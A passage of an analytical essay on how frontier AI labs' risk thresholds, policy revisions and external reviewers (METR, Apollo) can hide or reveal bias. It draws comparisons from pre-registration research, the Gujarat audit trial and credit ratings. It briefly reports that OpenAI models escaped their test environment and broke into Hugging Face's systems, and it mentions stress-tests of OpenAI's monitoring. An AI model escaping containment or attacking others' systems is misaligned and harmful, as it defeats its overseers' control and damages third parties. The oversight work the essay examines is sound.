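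If Anthropic's explanation is right, re-asking only one side may have done little harm. Suppose that 80% of the alarming answers were mistakes, but only 5% of the reassuring ones. Re-asking only the five people who gave alarming answers would leave one such answer, compared with about 1.6 if everyone were re-asked. To learn which assumption is closer to the truth, Anthropic would have had to re-ask some of the eleven who gave reassuring answers too.

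### Checking both sides

The easiest remedy is to follow up with everyone, or with a random selection from each side. In a survey of sixteen people, following up with everyone would have meant eleven more short conversations. If a lab only has time to question people whose answers conflict, it should do so in both directions. It should question someone who says the model can replace a researcher but doubts it can manage a week's work, and also someone who says the model cannot replace a researcher but reports that it multiplied their own output several times. Publishing the answers from before and after the follow-ups would let readers see how much they changed.

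Hiding the survey's purpose is harder, because staff at a lab will recognise a question about replacing researchers whatever the survey is called. The lab can still remove wording that suggests an expected answer, as METR recommended, and ask about particular tasks instead of the threshold itself. Anonymity would protect people who give unwelcome answers, but it would also stop the lab from clearing up misunderstandings. Someone outside the team that wants the answer could instead hold the names and follow up with respondents, without telling that team who said what.

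A lab also needs to decide in advance when it will stop checking. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a team reruns the test after each alarm, stopping at the first pass or after three runs, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, provided the errors are independent. The team ignores no result, but it biases the outcome by treating a pass as final and an alarm as a reason to try again. If it instead commits to running the test three times and going by the majority, the chance of a wrong pass falls to about 10%.

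For the February survey, a stopping rule would have fixed how many rounds of questions to ask and how many alarming answers would count against the model. Anthropic had set no such number. It expected only that a model over the threshold would get "many" affirmative answers across most or all parts of the company, which leaves unclear whether five out of sixteen would qualify.

Treating both sides equally would still not help if all sixteen employees were guessing. METR had found in earlier experiments with software developers that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, and it especially doubted that they could predict what better scaffolding would do for a model they had hardly used. One reason for doubt is that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the code-speed task. METR therefore recommended adding measurements that do not depend on staff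 opinion, such as how much compute an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance and how much the lab spends on different research inputs.

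## Risk thresholds fixed in advance

When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6, it had not decided how many alarming answers would count against the model. Scientists address this kind of problem through pre-registration, which means publishing what they will measure, how they will analyse it and which result would support their hypothesis before they collect data. A risk threshold applies the same idea to a product. The lab sets the standard before anyone knows whether the product will meet it, and if the lab later changes the standard, outsiders can compare the two versions.

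Pre-registration works by removing choices researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data can report a success that often, and may sincerely believe they picked the outcome that mattered most. If they name one outcome beforehand, the chance stays at 5%.

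A lab's threshold needs five things to work in the same way:

- **A measurable quantity**, such as "working attacks on 5 of these 20 programs" instead of "significant help to attackers".
- **A named test**, including the tools and the number of attempts the model gets, because these can change the score a great deal.
- **A stated response**, such as stopping a training run. Otherwise the lab can cross the threshold and carry on.
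- **A dated public text**, so that anyone can check whether the standard came before the result.
- **Someone else who scores it**, since a lab that marks its own test can lean towards a pass without changing a word of the policy.

DuPont's pledge on CFCs had only the stated response and the public text.

### What changed when scientists had to commit

The best-known evidence comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed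 a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not registered the trials in advance.

But ordinary care for heart patients improved over those decades, which could explain part of the drop because a new drug had less to add. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. They found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results. The placebo check does not rule out the effect of better care, because patients on a placebo usually get ordinary care too.

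In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 registered reports from roughly the same period. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% should have been supported.

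Other explanations are possible here too. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and people often replicate findings they doubt. Among registered reports that tested something new, the rate was still only 50%, though researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas. Registered reports also remove two sources of bias at once: the researcher's freedom to adjust the analysis and the journal's preference for positive results. The two comparisons make it likely that committing in advance matters, but they can't show how much of the drop it caused.

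Research on switched outcomes in clinical trials is closer to the labs' situation, because it shows what people do with a standard they have already published. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found 147 trials with an adequate registration. In 46 of them, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The direction of the change was clear in 23 of these, and 19 favoured a statistically significant result. If either direction had been equally likely, a split this lopsided towards significance would occur about once in 800 tries.

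Registration did not prevent those switches, but it allowed someone to count them. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them, and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals printed 23 of the letters. A public commitment is therefore a weak check unless someone compares it with what happened and can publicize the result.

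### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a sentence later quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months. As a safety margin, the tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) short of the dangerous level.

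When commitments are numerical, even small failures are easy to identify. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that in one area the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which seems right. The new version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, since the three-month schedule had led to rushed testing and the best tests kept changing. But apart from the longer interval, the changes replaced requirements that outsiders could check with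 judgments made by Anthropic.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this central commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

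Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it must. Both commitments specify a response, but what triggers them is Anthropic's own opinion of its rivals, on which it concedes it will often lack information. The first commitment lapses as soon as the company stops believing it has a significant lead, and outsiders would find that belief hard to check.

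Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One such requirement was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND had called "currently not possible".

These reasons differ in how well they explain the timing. RAND published its report in May 2024, and Anthropic kept its promise through three later revisions, so the report can't explain its change of mind in 2026. Two and a half years of slow government action were new evidence, because Anthropic had originally hoped that governments would be helping by the time the hardest requirements applied. The unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite a threshold, or to act before a model has definitely crossed it, as Anthropic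 says it did in doubtful cases, but a much weaker reason to give up the response. The argument's central danger was that a careful developer would stop while the others raced ahead, and Anthropic said this had "not yet arisen".

On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, in the rewrite, it replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to it. The requirements that might have forced a pause belonged to higher levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. Anthropic therefore gave up its commitment to pause before keeping it had become expensive, so outsiders will never learn whether it would have paused.

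In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. That judgment depends on whether a company may withdraw a promise before the condition that triggers it arises. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. But other companies, employees and officials had relied on it, and the first version was valuable largely because a pause would be costly.

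### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The version revised in April 2025 has two capability thresholds instead (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI may release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, the higher level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds, but it makes the two versions hard to compare line by line.

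The same revision allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. This is better than an unannounced exception because everyone can read the conditions beforehand and would know when OpenAI had used the rule. But OpenAI would be the judge of whether the conditions held, and a rival's reckless release is when it would have the most to gain commercially from lowering its standards.

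OpenAI also does its own scoring. An internal group of its leaders reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Company leadership can reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the revision, called the High threshold for hacking vague and said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

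In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model, but the description of the danger beside that rule mentions models that can also act on their own for long periods. Someone could honestly read the rule as covering all High models or only those that can also act on their own in this way.

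### The pause in August 2026

OpenAI's framework had a stated response for its highest threshold, and in 2026 a model reached it. The company's own announcements give this sequence:

- In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI at once stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.
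- On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a different, unreleased model. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.
- On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold.
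- On August 28, OpenAI restarted that run.
- On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

Accounts differ on what triggered the pause. Fortune (2026) linked it to the framework, which had committed OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level. It also quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, to make its systems more secure. The dates favour the second account. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense on August 18. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause had begun by August 4, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August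 6.

The threshold therefore seems to have prompted the selective pause of August 7 and contributed to the longer delays, while the two-week pause began as a response to a security failure. No threshold in the framework covers a model breaking out of a test, so OpenAI did more in July than its policy plainly required. In August it arguably did less, because a strict reading of "halt further development" would have stopped all work on Astra once it was Critical. But the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was specifying them as work continued.

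In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. By August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. It had fixed a threshold in advance but had not published a standard for when it could resume, and it set that standard while it had an expensive model waiting.

Outsiders also disputed the score. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted two people at advocacy groups who thought the model behind the Hugging Face attack already looked Critical on a plain reading. The definition of Critical covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given a general goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High at most. An outside scorer could have settled questions such as whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened and whether the attack was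 new enough.

The pause is still some evidence that OpenAI's judgment responded to danger. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and monitoring now added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covered. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted, and investors may not welcome delays. But any company whose product had just broken into another firm would want to secure its laboratory, even if it cared only about lawsuits and customers. The pause also later became useful publicity. When the Associated Press asked in September what the labs gained from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the pause, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A pause triggered by a test score alone, with no public scandal, would have been stronger evidence.

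### How to read a revision

To judge whether a lab is learning or making excuses, a reader can list each change and note whether it loosened or tightened the policy, how close a model was to the threshold, and what reason the lab gave.

| Change | Direction | How close | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | Looser | It had just missed the deadline by three days | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
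| October 2024: Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Tighter | No model had reached it | Fast progress could outrun safety testing |
| April 2025: OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | Looser | Within two months its models were approaching High in biology | A rival could raise the risk for everyone |
| May 2025: Anthropic's security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Anthropic first applied this security standard the same month | An argument about likely attackers |
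| February 2026: Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | Looser | Near the research threshold, further from levels that might force a pause | Unclear tests, slow governments, competitors |
| February 2026: Anthropic must publish risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | No model yet required the review | Openness and accountability |
| April 2026: Anthropic's research threshold means doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than the other reading | Staff were already reporting productivity gains | Readers found the wording unclear |
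| May 2026: Anthropic revises its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear from its summary | Two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale | To track the danger better |

The direction of a threshold revision is weak evidence of bias on its own. Careful people may well start with thresholds that are too strict, so even honest revisions would mostly loosen them. Suppose 70% of an honest lab's revisions loosen a threshold, compared with 90% of a biased lab's. A revision is then only about 1.3 times as likely to be a loosening if the lab is biased, but three times as likely to be a tightening if the lab is honest.

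When a lab weakens a risk threshold, how close its models were to that threshold can help show whether the decision was biased. A biased lab has little reason to weaken a rule until the rule is about to hurt its business. An honest lab that is correcting bad guesses would also correct thresholds its models are far from reaching. But honest labs learn most about a threshold when a model comes near it, because that is when they run the hardest tests, so a cluster of changes at that point doesn't prove bias.

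A change to a threshold should therefore be judged mostly by the reasons given for it. Useful reasons rest on something the lab could not have known when it set the threshold, and would persuade someone with no commercial interest in the change. Anthropic's reason for lengthening its testing interval meets these criteria fairly well, since it had tried the shorter interval and found that it got in the way of better tests. Its reason for changing the security standard meets them less well. The argument is reasonable, because the danger came mainly from large numbers of users and very few employees could steal a model. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and instead made it in the month when the standard started to apply.

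Anthropic also deserves credit for the rules it tightened. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But most of the 2026 additions concern what Anthropic must disclose and who may examine it. They make bias easier to find but would not by themselves delay a model.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Whatever the reviewers' motives, their description of the texts is easy to verify, but it is much harder to verify their implied explanation that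 the labs moved the thresholds because the thresholds would have constrained them.

### The labs' defence, and what would support it

The labs reply that the first thresholds were guesses. Anthropic wrote its policy when models were essentially chat programs, and had to guess what would make a future system dangerous. It now finds that models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this doesn't prove they could help anyone build a weapon. Longer laboratory studies might settle this, but a more powerful model is out before they finish. OpenAI's framework likewise dates mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. A lab that never revised such a document would be ignoring three years of evidence. A policy that a company expects to follow is also arguably better than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure.

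An honest lab may revise its thresholds because it has learned more, but a biased lab could give the same explanation, so readers would have to tell them apart by their record of revisions. If learning drives the revisions, some should tighten a threshold just as a model approaches it, even though this delays a product. The lab should be able to name the study or incident behind each change. It could also say beforehand what evidence would make it move a threshold, and apply the revised threshold only to models it has not yet tested. If it cannot wait for an untested model, it could publish the current model's result under both the old and the new wording.

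OpenAI came close to this with Astra. It had already announced that it would rewrite the framework, yet it reached the less convenient verdict by rating the model Critical under the existing definition. That counts in its favour, although OpenAI still judged for itself the safeguards it needed for release. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online and marks the changes in most revisions, so outsiders can more easily make the comparison that Goldacre's team had to do by hand. It has also promised to try not to weaken its published safety goals simply because it cannot meet them. By July 2026 it had revised the February rewrite four times, reaching version 3.4, so readers have to keep comparing versions.

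### Bias that a fixed threshold misses

A threshold can favour the lab that chose it even if the lab never changes it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the planning stage determines which harms get attention, how an organisation measures success and how much risk it accepts. A lab that leans towards launching could, in complete sincerity, set a high threshold at that stage. The 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework raised the concern that models might make human hackers far more effective well before they reached the High threshold, which required them to automate hacking.

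AI labs know more about a coming test result than medical researchers do, because they test earlier versions of a model during training and can often forecast how the next one will perform. A threshold set a month before the official test may therefore be no more independent of the result than one set afterwards. For its date to be even rough evidence that the result didn't influence it, the lab must have set the threshold before it could predict which side the next model would fall on.

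How a lab runs a test can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a policy sets the danger level at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves each one 15% of the time. The model scores about 15% if it gets one attempt per task, which is well below the threshold, but about 80% if it gets ten independent attempts. A real attacker would try many times. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not given models several attempts, which nobody would have noticed from reading the policy alone.

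## External red teams and reviewers

Someone who reruns a lab's tests can catch faults that its written policy would not reveal. Labs now invite outsiders to test their models and to review their risk reports, two tasks that require different skills. METR does both. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Two days later, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

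### What tests and reviews can find

Outside testers can expose bias in a lab's measurements. If a lab gave its model weak tools or little time, testers who try harder will get a higher score, and the difference shows how far the lab understated the model's ability. To do this, testers need good surrounding software as well as access to the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

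A tester could confirm every figure in a risk report without noticing that the lab had asked the wrong question or drawn a more reassuring conclusion than the answer supported. Catching those errors takes a reviewer. METR found the problems with Anthropic's staff survey by reading the questions and summaries of the follow-ups, and testing Opus 4.6 would not have revealed them. But reviewers depend on what the lab supplies, and may approve a well-reasoned argument based on a bad measurement.

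Neither red teaming nor external review reveals a lab's motives directly, and even the direction of the errors they find can mislead. A red team looks for failures, so it will mostly find dangers that the lab understated. Suppose a lab understates danger ten times and overstates it ten times, and a red team finds five of the understatements and none of the overstatements. The lab will look biased toward understating danger even though its errors were balanced. To learn anything from the direction of the errors, reviewers also have to look for places where the lab was too pessimistic.

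### What makes a reviewer independent

Labs, reviewers and journalists all use the word "independent", but a reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. Six questions cover most of it:

- Who selects the reviewer? A lab can pick honest people whose methods happen to suit it, as the companies in Holman and Bruner's model do.
- Who pays, and could an unwelcome finding cost the reviewer money or future work?
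- Who sets the scope? A thorough answer to an easy question may leave the hard one untouched.
- What can the reviewer see?
- Who decides what the public may read? If a lab can block reports, readers may see only the favourable ones, which are then worth little.
- Who checks the reviewer's own work?

### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to change the answers to several of these questions at once in real audits. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an auditor, who took readings in three seasons each year and reported to the plant and the regulator.

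The system's strict formal rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification over inaccurate reports. Yet plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The going price was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors did not take them all.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

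1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency rechecked a random 20% of readings, on unannounced visits and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if the rechecks showed their readings to be accurate.

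The agency also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without consequences for their auditors. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points (80%) less common. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

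Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports across the two. The same firms, with the same training, reported more truthfully when the plant could no longer choose or pay them and someone might check their work, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest people.

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so the trial is better evidence about lying than about motivated reasoning, though it bears on both. Max Bazerman, one of the psychologists behind the auditor experiments described earlier, and others had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues presented the trial partly as a test of that argument. In Gujarat, different incentives overcame most of whatever bias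 there was, at least for a quantity that an instrument can measure.

The trial cannot show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. Anyone who copies only part of the package may therefore not get the same result. For example, auditors paid from a central pool could take the higher fee and keep writing lenient reports if nobody rechecked them. If each reading had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, independently of the others, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

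Rechecking works better for some kinds of AI work than for others. A second team can rerun a jailbreak test two weeks later, but no measurement can show whether a lab was right to call a catastrophe very unlikely. The closest equivalent for that kind of judgment is a second reviewer who gets the same material without knowing what the first one concluded.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Honest differences, such as different methods, could explain a gap, but it is harder to see why they would make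 it grow with the money involved.

In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that distance from the customer may help even without full independence, so a lab might get better risk estimates from staff with no part in the launch.

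In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment for their ratings up front. An agency then earns its fee even if the customer dislikes the rating, though it may still want the customer's next contract. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had earlier supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, which would have weakened the same incentive for auditors, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

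### From approval to redaction

METR's agreements with the labs have changed quickly. Some early ones required it to submit certain evaluation reports for a company's review and approval. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which covered the industry as a whole. But a company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If a company had withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, readers would not have known, and the effect on what they learned about that company could have been much the same as a veto. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

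The arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 goes further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access" and said the team would publish its results. Six METR employees got company equipment, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

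The terms METR described for its first big assessment at Anthropic, published on November 5, were less generous than those announced. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The METR team had started work on August 12, two months before the announcement, so the assessment probably ran on older terms. If so, the narrower right to redact in the announcement is still untested.

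| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens, equipment and office space |
| What can the reviewer see? | The plant, in three seasons a year | The same | Internal tools, data and staff |
| Who rechecks the work? | Hardly anyone | An independent agency | No official body |

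METR's access has improved most. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR received five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material was useful, but Anthropic had written nearly all of it. By autumn, METR staff were interviewing employees and analysing the company's data themselves. However, the arrangement still resembles Gujarat's old system in how reviewers are selected and their work is rechecked. In that system, companies chose their own auditors and the audits weren't routinely rechecked.

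### Just under two

Access to private documents helped METR in its work on Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x, its threshold for AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

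METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate, and defensible if Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5%, and the wording made a figure almost equal to two sound clearly lower. An outsider who could only test the models would not have discovered this.

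In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its evidence on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It roughly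 guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of a benchmark index from the research group Epoch. On that index, METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a true figure above 2 was almost as likely as one below it. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An analyst who wanted a figure above or below 2 could have chosen a reasonable method that produced it. METR faces the same temptation as Anthropic, but it reported the whole range, so readers can at least see how much the result depends on the method.

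Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercially convenient, because secrecy that slows a dangerous race also protects trade secrets. A lab worried about the race and a lab worried about its competitors would probably cut many of the same passages, so the amount of redaction is weak evidence of the motive.

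Knowing whether a lab redacts more alarming than reassuring evidence would be more informative. A lab protecting secrets should remove both kinds about equally often, while a lab protecting its reputation should remove mostly alarming evidence. METR has seen both kinds and could count the redactions of each without revealing what they contain. It already lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The count would be rough, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

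Anthropic did not withhold the unwelcome verdict on the threshold from the public, but this counts in its favour only if it could have. METR reported that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, so the disclosure may be due more to the terms of the agreement than to Anthropic's restraint.

### Reviewing the method first

METR has also reviewed a lab's methods, making recommendations in 2025 on the experiments that OpenAI ran to assess the dangers of gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and modify. That October, METR published details of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Advice on method is especially useful before a lab knows its results, when neither side can tell which choice will make the model look safe. A biased lab would tend to accept the easy changes and refuse the ones most likely to uncover a danger, so a published list of what a lab adopted and rejected,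 with reasons, is more useful than a bare statement that it consulted experts.

OpenAI's newer agreements are broader. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of assessments inside the company. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.

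OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI would find it easier to confirm statements that make it look good, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

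Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The new agreements fall short of this, as Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He still praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

### The case against the reviewers

METR's critics doubt that better terms can make it independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with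 or dated.

The strongest point is about Anthropic's power over its evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement with them to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it disliked their last report, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to word criticisms gently.

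Relying on a company for access should push a reviewer towards agreeing with it, so METR's disagreements with Anthropic carry more weight than its approvals. In May and again in November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but disputed an important part of Anthropic's case. A reviewer trying only to please Anthropic would have left out the objections, but one that also wanted to please the public might have written much the same thing. The record is therefore encouraging but not decisive.

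Social ties are harder to assess. They might make METR staff reluctant to embarrass people they know. People who have discussed AI risk together for years may also share the same blind spots, and a reviewer cannot catch an error that it also makes. When METR agrees with Anthropic, the two judgments are therefore less independent than they look. The Gujarat result is only partly reassuring. Auditors there presumably kept their old acquaintances at the plants when the system changed, and they still reported more honestly, but they were reading instruments rather than judging an argument.

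Reviewers with no connection to the labs would be hard to find, because people who understand the models well enough are likely to have trained, worked or lived alongside lab employees. Disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would reduce the influence of these ties without excluding most of the experts.

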